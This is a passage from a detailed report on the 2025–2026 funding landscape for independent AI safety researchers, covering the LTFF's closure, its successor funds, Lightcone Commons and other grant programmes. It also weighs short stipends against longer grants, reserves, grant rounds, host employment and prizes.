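Parikh also thought the field needed the LTFF less than before. The fund had few competitors when it started in 2017, but by 2026 other funders were making many grants for technical safety research, career changes and policy. However, an earlier appeal for donations, *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, reported that proposed alternatives often died quickly or did something narrower, though it welcomed other funders' work on career development. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which LTFF people announced in 2023, fits this pattern. It supports only projects that it finds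 itself, and it had announced no grants on its website by November 2026.

According to the same appeal, $1 million paid for roughly ten person-years of career transitions and independent research, and the LTFF needed well over $1 million a year to do its job. By that estimate, all the LTFF's 2025 grants together would have paid for fewer than twelve person-years.

### The last $3.7 million

Parikh decided against handing the fund's name to a new team because he thought that the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team hadn't earned that reputation, good or bad. The managers also felt bound to spend the remaining donations as donors had expected. They kept about three-quarters, or $2.8 million, for existing applicants and similar projects, and gave the other $0.9 million to the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

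Most of the $2.8 million was to go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which lists the LTFF's contribution as about $2 million. Habryka was both an LTFF manager and the head of the platform receiving the money, so Lightcone waived its 5% fee, about $100,000, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

The managers transferred nearly all live applications to Lightcone Commons where the applicant had agreed. Applicants didn't have to write a new proposal, but those seeking six months of living costs were now in the same pool as organisations seeking far more.

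### The Transformative AI Fund

The Transformative AI Fund takes applications all year from individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects. EA Funds describes the fund's typical grant as $10,000 to $150,000, a range that includes nearly all the stipends the LTFF used to pay. The fund's seed money would pay for just over 20 stipends at the LTFF's 2022 median of $40,000. The fund sought more donations from the start.

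Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the fund full time. His team hopes to repeat the recent growth of EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund, which it credits mainly to having a full-time head. Parikh, who advises the new fund, doubts that full-time grantmaking helps people develop deep views about a field. A full-time grantmaker is probably better for researchers who need a grant to pay next month's rent, because they need a prompt and predictable answer. A researcher with an unusual mathematical idea might prefer a part-time manager who works on similar problems.

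The fund's purpose also differs slightly from what many independent researchers want. Lundin's team thinks the field has plenty of training courses and fellowships but too few organisations to employ the people who complete them. The team wants to make it less risky to found such organisations, and expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. Individuals can still apply, but a new project fits the term "early-stage" better than a fourth stipend for the same line of research.

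EA Funds gives a response time of six to eight weeks, although in the autumn the application form carried a warning to expect longer. The team promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026. On 1 November the public database listed no grants from the new fund, but it also listed no third-quarter grants from any of EA Funds' other funds, so this isn't evidence that the team had made none.

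Small donors had less guidance about where to give in the meantime. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that since 2023 the organisation, which advises donors, had relied for its own catastrophic risk fund on the LTFF and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, both of which are closing. Giving What We Can evaluated the LTFF favourably in 2023 but doesn't think that verdict applies to a new team. It will probably review the successor in early 2027.

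### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It uses a version of the S-process, which lets several donors share the cost of projects that their chosen evaluators like. Individuals can apply from almost anywhere, though Habryka (2026) warned in *Lightcone Commons* that sending money to Russia or India was close to impossible. The application form has four required sections, on the work, the use of the money, the people involved and the logistics.

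He expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. In October Nathan Young, one of the evaluators, put the total at about $50 million, and the figure on the website was later about $45 million. Recommendations were due around 23 October. By 1 November Lightcone had apparently told applicants the outcome but had published no results. Only one award was public by then, $275,000 to Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company that had announced the grant itself. Nobody can yet say how much of the money went to people without an organisation.

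The original timetable suited organisations better than people living on stipends. Rounds were planned for every three months, with decisions two months after each deadline, so an applicant who just missed a deadline would wait five months for an answer. Payment could take another month. In the worst case, a researcher on a six-month stipend would have to apply for the next one on the day the first began to avoid a gap.

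Lightcone tried to reduce this problem with direct grants. A donor gives a chosen person a budget to spend immediately, and the next round pays that budget back. Suppose a direct grantor gives a researcher $10,000 in September, and in October the evaluators' recommendations come to $40,000 for the same work. Of that $40,000, $10,000 goes back to the grantor and $30,000 goes to the researcher, who has received the first $10,000 a month earlier. Habryka planned only a limited number of direct grants in the first round, but wanted most successful applicants in later rounds to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks.

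By November Lightcone was aiming for monthly rounds. Habryka had said in September that he hoped to reach this in the first quarter of 2027 and to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. Lightcone has not yet reached that speed, which would be faster than the LTFF's median of 29 days in its best-documented period.

Donors can leave at any time before a round ends. Once they approve the final list, they commit to sending the money within two months. If a donor doesn't, Lightcone bars them from future rounds and promises to look for a replacement. Applicants therefore have reasonable protection after the final list is approved, but none while donors are still deciding how much to give.

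Evaluators get 2% of the money donors send through them, which makes small grants less profitable for the time they take. If an evaluator directs $1 million, the fee is $20,000 whether the money goes to one organisation or to 25 researchers at $40,000 each, but reading about 25 researchers takes much longer. Evaluators may well ignore this incentive, since many of them care about the field for its own sake, and donors could favour those who find good small grants.

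Lightcone also doesn't require evaluators to read every application. One evaluator explained why in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which uses the same process, had over 200 applications in its 2026 round even after filtering. It asked each evaluator for about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. This evaluator had consistently spent longer than that, sometimes several times as long. At Lightcone, a screening team reads every application, and evaluators then concentrate on areas they know. This may mean that a specialist judges an agent foundations proposal much better. But an unknown applicant in a subject that no evaluator has chosen could pass the screening and still not be considered seriously.

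### grantmaking.ai and other open calls

grantmaking.ai ran a $1 million round in the summer of 2026 with money from Anton Makiievskyi. It offered $5,000 to $50,000 for work on existential risks from AI. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, individuals needed no legal entity, and the round covered career transitions and exploratory work if the applicant's record justified it. Three people with other jobs in or around the field, including MATS's chief executive, Ryan Kidd, reviewed the applications.

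The round received 581 applications and funded 33, or 5.7%. The average grant was $30,303, which would support one person for about four and a half months at the LTFF's median monthly rate. Reviewers screened out 143 applications and endorsed 91. If all 33 winners came from those 91, another 58 endorsed applications went unfunded in the round. Funding them at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million.

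During the application period, someone in an online discussion of the round had told a potential applicant that there seemed to be more money than great applications. The 58 endorsements don't quite refute this, because endorsed is a lower standard than great and some of these people may have found money elsewhere, for example through Lightcone, which imported applications from grantmaking.ai. Still, a good application wasn't enough to ensure funding. The organisers published a review of the round in August and said that future plans would take time. By November they hadn't announced a second round.

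Several smaller programmes were also open to individuals, all described by Manifund:

- The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on building AI systems that accept correction from people. Its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500. It had also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work by the end of September.
- The Falcon Fund, on Manifund's website, has $500,000 to spend, mainly in grants of $25,000 to $150,000, and aims to decide within about a week. It had made five grants by late September.
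- The GTR AI Safety Fund opened in September with €50 million from the German investor Jan Beckers, to be spent over three to seven years. It takes people at any stage of their careers and aims to give a decision or an invitation to a call within 21 days.

GTR may matter most to researchers who want steady funding, because its donor has committed money for several years. However, it hasn't published grant sizes, and individual grants could still last only six months.

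### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants in 2025. In its main round of 2026 it recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, though it had expected $20 million to $40 million for all of its 2026 rounds. Jaan Tallinn funded the 2025 round, and in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined him and supplied nearly half the money. The average recommendation rose from about $390,000 to $549,000, so most of this money wasn't for ordinary stipends.

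Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that organises the round, acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. He also said some applications the evaluators wanted to fund had not gone forward. After the fund announced its recommendations on 30 September, it revised the total down by about $1.4 million and warned that details might change again.

On 3 October SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth, the independent researcher whose earlier grants came from the LTFF. In a statement quoted by Manifund, it wrote that after the announcement it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, a faster award that SFF makes outside its main rounds, but the funders would not pay the rest of the recommended amount. He no longer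 appears in the list of 2026 recommendations. No public reply from him has been found.

### Did individuals' odds improve?

Total giving grew sharply. Manifund's figures for the 13 funders in its main table add up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These sums are rough because they count some money twice, several 2026 figures are estimates, two funders have no figure for 2025, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, not just AI.

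Six of the 13 take general applications, meaning that people can propose their own projects:

| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 funders | $566 million | $1,852 million |
| The six with general applications | $42 million | $142 million |
| The same, without SFF | $7 million | $78 million |
| The same, without SFF or Lightcone Commons | $7 million | $33 million |

The six funders' share of the total was between 7% and 8% in both years. SFF dominates that group and mostly supports organisations. Excluding SFF, the money behind open applications rose roughly elevenfold, but more than half of the 2026 figure is Lightcone's first round. The last row is therefore the safest indication of what had improved for individuals, though it also includes many grants to organisations. It rose almost fivefold but was still less than 2% of all giving.

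The largest funders mostly wanted to build organisations. On 9 September, five days after handing its career grants to BlueDot, Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, with awards starting at $200,000. Far more money was available to independent researchers willing to hire staff and run an organisation than to those who wanted to keep working alone. Some good researchers would make poor managers, and the growth in funding helped them much less.

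Acceptance rates give a gloomier picture than the totals:

| Programme | Applications | Funded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19% |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 5.7% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | Over 100 | 8 | Under 8% |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | Under 7.5% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |

The last two programmes are only loosely comparable. The British government's Alignment Project drew applicants from 466 institutions, according to UK AISI, and makes much larger awards than a typical stipend. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) covers a programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten that also funds work unrelated to AI. But neither is evidence that open calls had become easy to win.

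A researcher in 2026 could apply to several programmes, though. If four funders each accept 6% of applicants and decide independently, the chance of at least one grant is 1 − 0.94⁴, or about 22%. That is slightly better than the LTFF's 19% in its bad year and well below its 37% in 2022 and early 2023. The real chance is probably lower, because the decisions aren't independent. Parikh, Habryka and Lundin all evaluated for Lightcone Commons, and Marcus Abramovitch reviewed for grantmaking.ai and leads the Falcon Fund. An applicant who fails to persuade one evaluator may face the same doubts at another fund.

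The odds of getting a grant were almost certainly better than in 2025. The LTFF made only 20 grants that year, and unless applications had also collapsed, it must have accepted far fewer than 19% of them. Newcomers who fitted BlueDot's career grants probably had the best prospects. The odds for established researchers who wanted to continue alone depend heavily on how many stipends Lightcone paid.

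Many funders expected far more money to come from employees of AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, which would let employees sell their shares and donate some of the proceeds. Lundin's team cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to the amount people intend to give across all causes. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of funding depended on the two companies' listings.

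*Introducing Lightcone Commons* expected most of this money to miss small projects by default. New donors would be busy and wary of requests for money, so they would give to well-known organisations or cautious intermediaries, or put off giving for years. Platforms such as Lightcone may change that by searching for projects on donors' behalf, but they can't do much about the donors' shared dependence on AI company shares. If those shares fell sharply, many donors could cut back together, as happened on a smaller scale when technology stocks and cryptocurrency fell before the LTFF's shortage in 2023.

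## The case for short grants, and proposals to make them steadier

More money from AI company employees would not by itself make grants to individuals longer or more reliable. That also depends on whether funders think small, short grants are a good way to support research, and on who they think should bear the risk when a grant ends.

### Why fund individuals

A funder usually can't tell from an application whether a newcomer will be good at alignment research. A six-month stipend of $40,000 is a fairly cheap way for both the funder and the newcomer to find out.

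In a question session that Linch opened in September 2023, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) managers tried to estimate the dollar value of a researcher's work. Supporting a researcher costs about $100,000 a year. At a 10% discount rate, paying that every year forever is equivalent to paying $1 million now ($100,000 ÷ 0.10). The manager valued the labour of someone just good enough to fund at $1 million to $2 million in 2028 donations, and thought a decent number of people might be worth ten times as much and a rare few a hundred times as much.

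Suppose a $40,000 stipend reveals someone whose work is worth $10 million and costs $1 million to support, a gain of $9 million. The stipend would pay for itself if it had more than a 1 in 225 chance of finding such a person. These figures are guesses, and the calculation should count only people the field would otherwise have missed. But even if the gain were ten times smaller, the chance would need to be only about 1 in 23.

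Austin Chen of Manifund made a similar argument in a comment on Linch's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023). He imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do almost nothing. Funding them all does about 600 units of net good. A careful funder who avoided all four harmful projects would do better on average only if the chance of also funding the excellent one were above 60%.

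Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can do much greater harm. His examples were someone who argues badly for AI safety in public and someone careless with dangerous information. Chen agreed that the balance mattered. If two projects each did 1,000 units of good and three each did 1,000 units of harm, funding them all would give a net −1,000. Kaufman's objection probably applies less to a beginner's interpretability project than to public campaigning, so it is a stronger argument for extra checks on some grants than against stipends in general.

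Small grants also reach people other funders can't easily serve. In their 2024 appeal for donations, the LTFF's managers wrote that most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that others accepted applications only at certain times or wanted a long track record. EA Funds believes that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens.

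The 2024 appeal also argued that the field needs researchers who don't depend on AI companies. The companies' safety teams fund a large share of technical safety research, and people hoping to work there may be reluctant to criticise them. According to the appeal, most other big funders have real or perceived conflicts of interest, such as having donors with large investments in AI companies.

This is a good argument for funding individuals but a weak one for funding them for only six months. A researcher who expects to need a job when the grant ends still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Similarly, the argument about cheap tests supports a short first grant more than a short third one, because by then the funder should know a lot about the person.

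### Weak supervision and little feedback

Linch and calebp included weak supervision in their own list of reasons not to donate to the LTFF. The fund's managers had much less control over grantees than the head of an organisation has over staff, and gave them less guidance. Small grants also supported a "culture and community of grantseekers", some of whom might have done more good in technology, policy or academia. Linch and calebp considered these problems structural and did not expect to solve them.

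The managers' limited hours would have made closer supervision very difficult. Asya Bergal wrote in *reflections on my time on the long term future fund* that they generally worked three to ten hours a week for the fund. Five managers working five hours a week would have had about an hour and a half for each of the 878 applications in the year to March 2023, with no time left for people they had already funded. Bergal thought the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

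Rejected applicants rarely learned why. Linch once wrote fairly detailed feedback for an applicant, but someone talked him out of sending it, and he later thought they probably had good reasons. SoGive's much smaller grants programme relied heavily on junior staff and gave feedback to every applicant. Caleb Parikh doubted that this would work for the LTFF, since he believed SoGive had 26 applicants and the LTFF had about 1,000 a year. But a fund could start by giving feedback to people seeking a renewal, who are fewer and probably have more use for it.

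### Adverse selection

Adverse selection happens when the people still looking for money are worse prospects, on average, than everyone who first applied. Suppose 100 people apply to a fund and 40 of them would do good work. The fund accepts 30 of those 40 and 6 of the others. If everyone it rejected applies to a second fund, only 10 of that fund's 64 applicants, or 16%, would do good work.

Linch gave anonymised examples of rejected applications. An academic described a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Linch it was common there. Another applicant had produced no results from an earlier grant and didn't explain why. Mediocre results from an earlier grant were perhaps the most common reason for rejection on his list. Some cases involved the applicant's character, including credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Other funders or private donors later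 paid for many of these projects.

The LTFF usually kept its reasons private, partly because some rested on confidential information and partly because publishing them could discourage people from applying. This silence could easily mislead other funders. Several donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could pay sooner. In several cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

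But a rejection isn't always strong evidence against someone. Niki Kotsenko, a commenter, noted that it is no evidence at all if the funder liked everything about the project but ran out of money. In the example above, a fund with half the money might accept 15 of the good applicants and 3 of the others. Of the 82 people it rejected, 25 (30%) would do good work. Someone the LTFF turned down during its 2023 shortage was probably a better prospect than someone it turned down in early 2022.

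Caution also has drawbacks. Linch once had minor concerns about an applicant's history, but another funder paid for the work before he could look into them, apparently without similar checks. None of his concerns turned out to be justified.

Hiring more people to check applications is harder than it sounds. *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, a study of funding for effective altruism's own infrastructure, called it fairly straightforward. EA Funds strongly disagreed in a reply, arguing that an inexperienced grantmaker's mistakes can be very damaging, partly because of adverse selection.

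### Mentors, PhDs and organisations

Donors could instead pay for places where researchers have supervisors and colleagues. The LTFF's managers partly agreed in the 2024 appeal. They admitted that a grantee's experience could be quite poor, and thought that mentors and an organised programme probably helped trainees a lot. They expected to make fewer grants to people at the very start of their careers.

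A PhD can also cost less per month. The Long-Term Future Fund's lightly fictionalised list of borderline cases includes $60,000 for six months of independent research and $175,000 for three years of PhD work on predicting how AI systems behave. That is $10,000 a month for the independent research and about $4,900 for the PhD, though a university may cover other costs of a PhD. Since both were borderline, the fund's managers apparently didn't think the PhD was a much better use of money.

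Mentored programmes don't remove the need for stipends either. According to the appeal, more than two-thirds of each MATS group usually applied to the LTFF, many with competitive applications. A stipend after a mentored programme seems better than a stipend alone, because the researcher starts with a topic and some experience, and the funder can ask a mentor who has watched them work.

### Longer grants

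At the LTFF's median rate in 2022, $1 million buys 25 six-month grants of $40,000. It could instead buy 12 one-year grants of $80,000 and one six-month grant. A third option is to start with 15 six-month grants and then fund the best five people for another year. All three plans pay for 150 months of research.

| Plan for $1 million | People tried | Longest funding for one person | Chance of trying someone exceptional |
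|---|---|---|---|
| 25 six-month grants | 25 | 6 months | 93% |
| 12 one-year grants and one six-month grant | 13 | 12 months | 75% |
| 15 six-month grants, then a year for five people | 15 | 18 months | 79% |

The last column assumes that one applicant in ten is exceptional. The chance that none of 25 people is exceptional is then 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, so the chance of at least one is about 93%.

The year-long grants give researchers more time to work before they have to look for money again. If each search takes a month away from research, 25 grants leave 125 months of research and 13 grants leave 137, about 10% more. They can also attempt slower projects, because they will have more work to show by the time they reapply.

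But twelve people who would have had a chance under the first plan get none. The funder also risks $80,000 rather than $40,000 on someone who may prove unsuited to research. LTFF grantees could return money if they found a job, which limits the waste, but a struggling grantee has less reason to do so.

The comparison also depends on how much a funder can learn in six months. If a year is enough to recognise 90% of exceptional researchers, the 12 one-year grants would identify 1.08 of them on average (12 × 0.1 × 0.9). The 25 six-month grants would match this if six months were enough to recognise 43% of exceptional researchers, but the share might be lower for slow theoretical work.

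The mixed plan looks best for most funders. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, Linch's advice from his early work at the LTFF, claims that the top grants are much better than the marginal ones even before anyone sees the results. If so, funders can offer longer grants to people they are already confident about and keep short ones for newcomers. JJ Hepburn, who closed AI Safety Support in 2023, has also argued that funders should treat renewals differently from first applications.

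### Final payments and notice

Hepburn complained, among other things, that refused renewals came with no severance pay. A fund could provide some by tapering payments after the grant ends. A researcher who had been getting $6,667 a month might get two-thirds of that in the first month after the grant and one-third in the second, for a total of $6,667.

If half of grantees needed this payment, it would add $3,333 to the average cost of a $40,000 grant, so $1 million would fund 23 grants instead of 25, but those 23 grantees would know that their income wouldn't stop suddenly. Ending the payment when the person found work would make it cheaper but slightly reduce the reward for taking a job quickly.

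Early notice costs less but gives the funder less evidence. Suppose a fund takes a month to decide and promises an answer two months before a grant ends. A researcher on a six-month grant would have to apply after three months, perhaps before the first experiments had worked. On a one-year grant, they could apply after nine months. Early notice is therefore much more useful when combined with longer grants.

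A promised date also needs a consequence if the fund misses it, such as extending the stipend until the fund gives an answer. At the median rate, a month's delay would then cost the fund $6,667 per person, a cost the researcher usually bears.

### Reserves

A fund with savings, which the LTFF didn't have, could protect applicants when donations fell. A fund that normally paid out $500,000 a month would need $3 million in reserve to continue for six months without donations. To build that reserve, it would have to postpone 75 stipends of $40,000, which would hurt current applicants in order to protect future ones.

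One LTFF manager suggested in the question session that research spending may have roughly logarithmic returns, so each doubling of the budget adds the same value. If so, spending $8 million in each of two years would achieve more than spending $12 million and then $4 million, because going from $4 million to $8 million doubles a year's budget, while going from $8 million to $12 million raises it by only 50%.

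However, people who expect very capable AI soon may think that money matters most now. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, it cited an argument that the next 12 to 18 months would have an outsized effect on whether the field grew large enough in time. If so, money held in a large reserve could be spent too late to help.

A fund could instead keep a smaller reserve for renewals only. If it had 50 current grantees and expected to renew half of them at $40,000 each, it would need $1 million. It could then judge renewal applications by its usual standard even if donations fell, although new applicants would bear more of the shortage.

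### Fixed rounds with dated decisions

Hepburn thinks applicants need certainty more than speed. In his view, expecting an answer in 30 days and getting it in 35 is worse than expecting it in 90 and getting it in 85. He thinks publishing a median response time can even make matters worse, because an applicant who has waited five days longer than the median can't tell whether the decision is late.

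He would run a fund in rounds, accepting applications and donations over the same 90 days. When the round closed, the fund would know how much money it had and could rank applicants against one another instead of judging each against a set standard. It would promise decisions by a date it could easily meet. Afterwards it would publish how much applicants had requested and how much it had paid, so rejected applicants and donors could see the gap.

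This would prevent one of the worst problems of 2023, when the LTFF held good applications while it waited for donations. The LTFF's early rounds had drawn about 50 applications each. Bergal thought the switch to rolling applications had made the fund considerably more useful, because it received good proposals that other funders didn't see. But it also made the fund less reliable, since managers had to track many separate deadlines instead of planning for one busy period. In the 2023 question session, someone at the fund said it should return to rounds if it couldn't hire more full-time staff.

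A grantmaker replied to Hepburn that many of the most valuable grants needed very quick answers, and that some applications took much longer to assess than others. Hepburn accepted that his fund wouldn't suit urgent cases and thought separate funders should handle them. Rounds help people who need to plan, but they delay grants for people with sudden needs. If decisions came 30 days after each 90-day round closed, someone who just missed a deadline would wait nearly 120 days.

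Grant rounds also cost money to run. According to Habryka, Lightspeed Grants paid five evaluators $20,000 each and used about eight months of staff time. He thought he would need around $500,000 a year to restart it, which is 5% of the roughly $10 million it distributed but would be half of a $1 million round.

### Several independent funders

Linch thought that having more funders could make projects more financially stable and increase the chance that someone would notice an unusual idea. Grantees could also criticise one funder with less fear of losing their income. These benefits depend on funders having different donors and evaluators, but in this field funders have often shared them.

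With more funders, applicants rejected by one can also try others. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested a private channel where grantmakers could ask one another about applicants. The LTFF and a team at Open Philanthropy had already been sharing information for about a year, but data protection made this difficult for most applications.

A commenter called Yellow objected that funders might spread judgements they considered too sensitive to publish and too minor to tell the applicant about. Linch thought funders should share their conclusions about misconduct and about earlier work that wasn't public, but not the fact that a proposal had fallen below their bar, or confidences such as a family tragedy that had stopped a project. These limits are sensible, but applicants still can't correct mistakes they never hear about. Linch also acknowledged that funders who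 consult one another closely may make the same mistakes.

Checking with other funders also takes time. Chen said that Manifund had consulted the LTFF or Lightspeed about only two of its first 20 or so grants, and he thought such coordination was worthwhile mainly for grants above $50,000. Most stipends are smaller than that, so they would usually go unchecked.

### Employment through a host organisation

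A nonprofit or university could employ researchers and let them choose their own topics. The researchers would have a regular salary, a notice period and someone to talk to about their work. The funder would avoid some of the legal complications of paying individuals.

Suppose employment adds 25% to the cost of an $80,000 stipend, for payroll taxes, benefits and administration. Each researcher would cost $100,000 a year, and $1 million would pay for 10 person-years instead of 12.5. If the host promised everyone two months' notice, it would need about $167,000 in reserve to cover all ten at once. Without that reserve, the researchers would still depend on the next grant despite having an employer.

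The host would also probably want a say in whom it employed and what they published, since it would share the blame if something went wrong. A researcher who became independent to pursue an unpopular idea might lose some of the freedom to do so. The arrangement is still likely to be worthwhile for someone who works alone mainly because no laboratory has offered them a job.

### Prizes for finished work

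A prize lets a funder judge a result instead of a proposal. This reduces adverse selection, because someone who produces nothing gets nothing. But the researcher bears nearly all the risk. If six months of work costs $40,000 in living expenses and has a 25% chance of winning, the prize must be $160,000 to cover that cost on average. Three out of four entrants would still lose money, so prizes favour those with savings or a job.

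Dawn Drescher, a co-founder of AI Safety Impact Markets, described a way for others to take on some of this risk. Donors back projects early, and evaluators later score what the projects produce. Donors who chose well get credit, which could help others decide whose judgement to follow. Drescher thought this system would deal with unpublished or careless work, but was more worried about plagiarism and dishonesty, and considered letting people report concerns anonymously.

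Under this system, a researcher would have to persuade an early donor to get money before finishing the work, much as they would a regrantor. Early donors might also prefer projects with quick, easily scored results. A researcher with a slow idea and no savings would still need someone willing to cover their living costs without knowing whether the idea would work.
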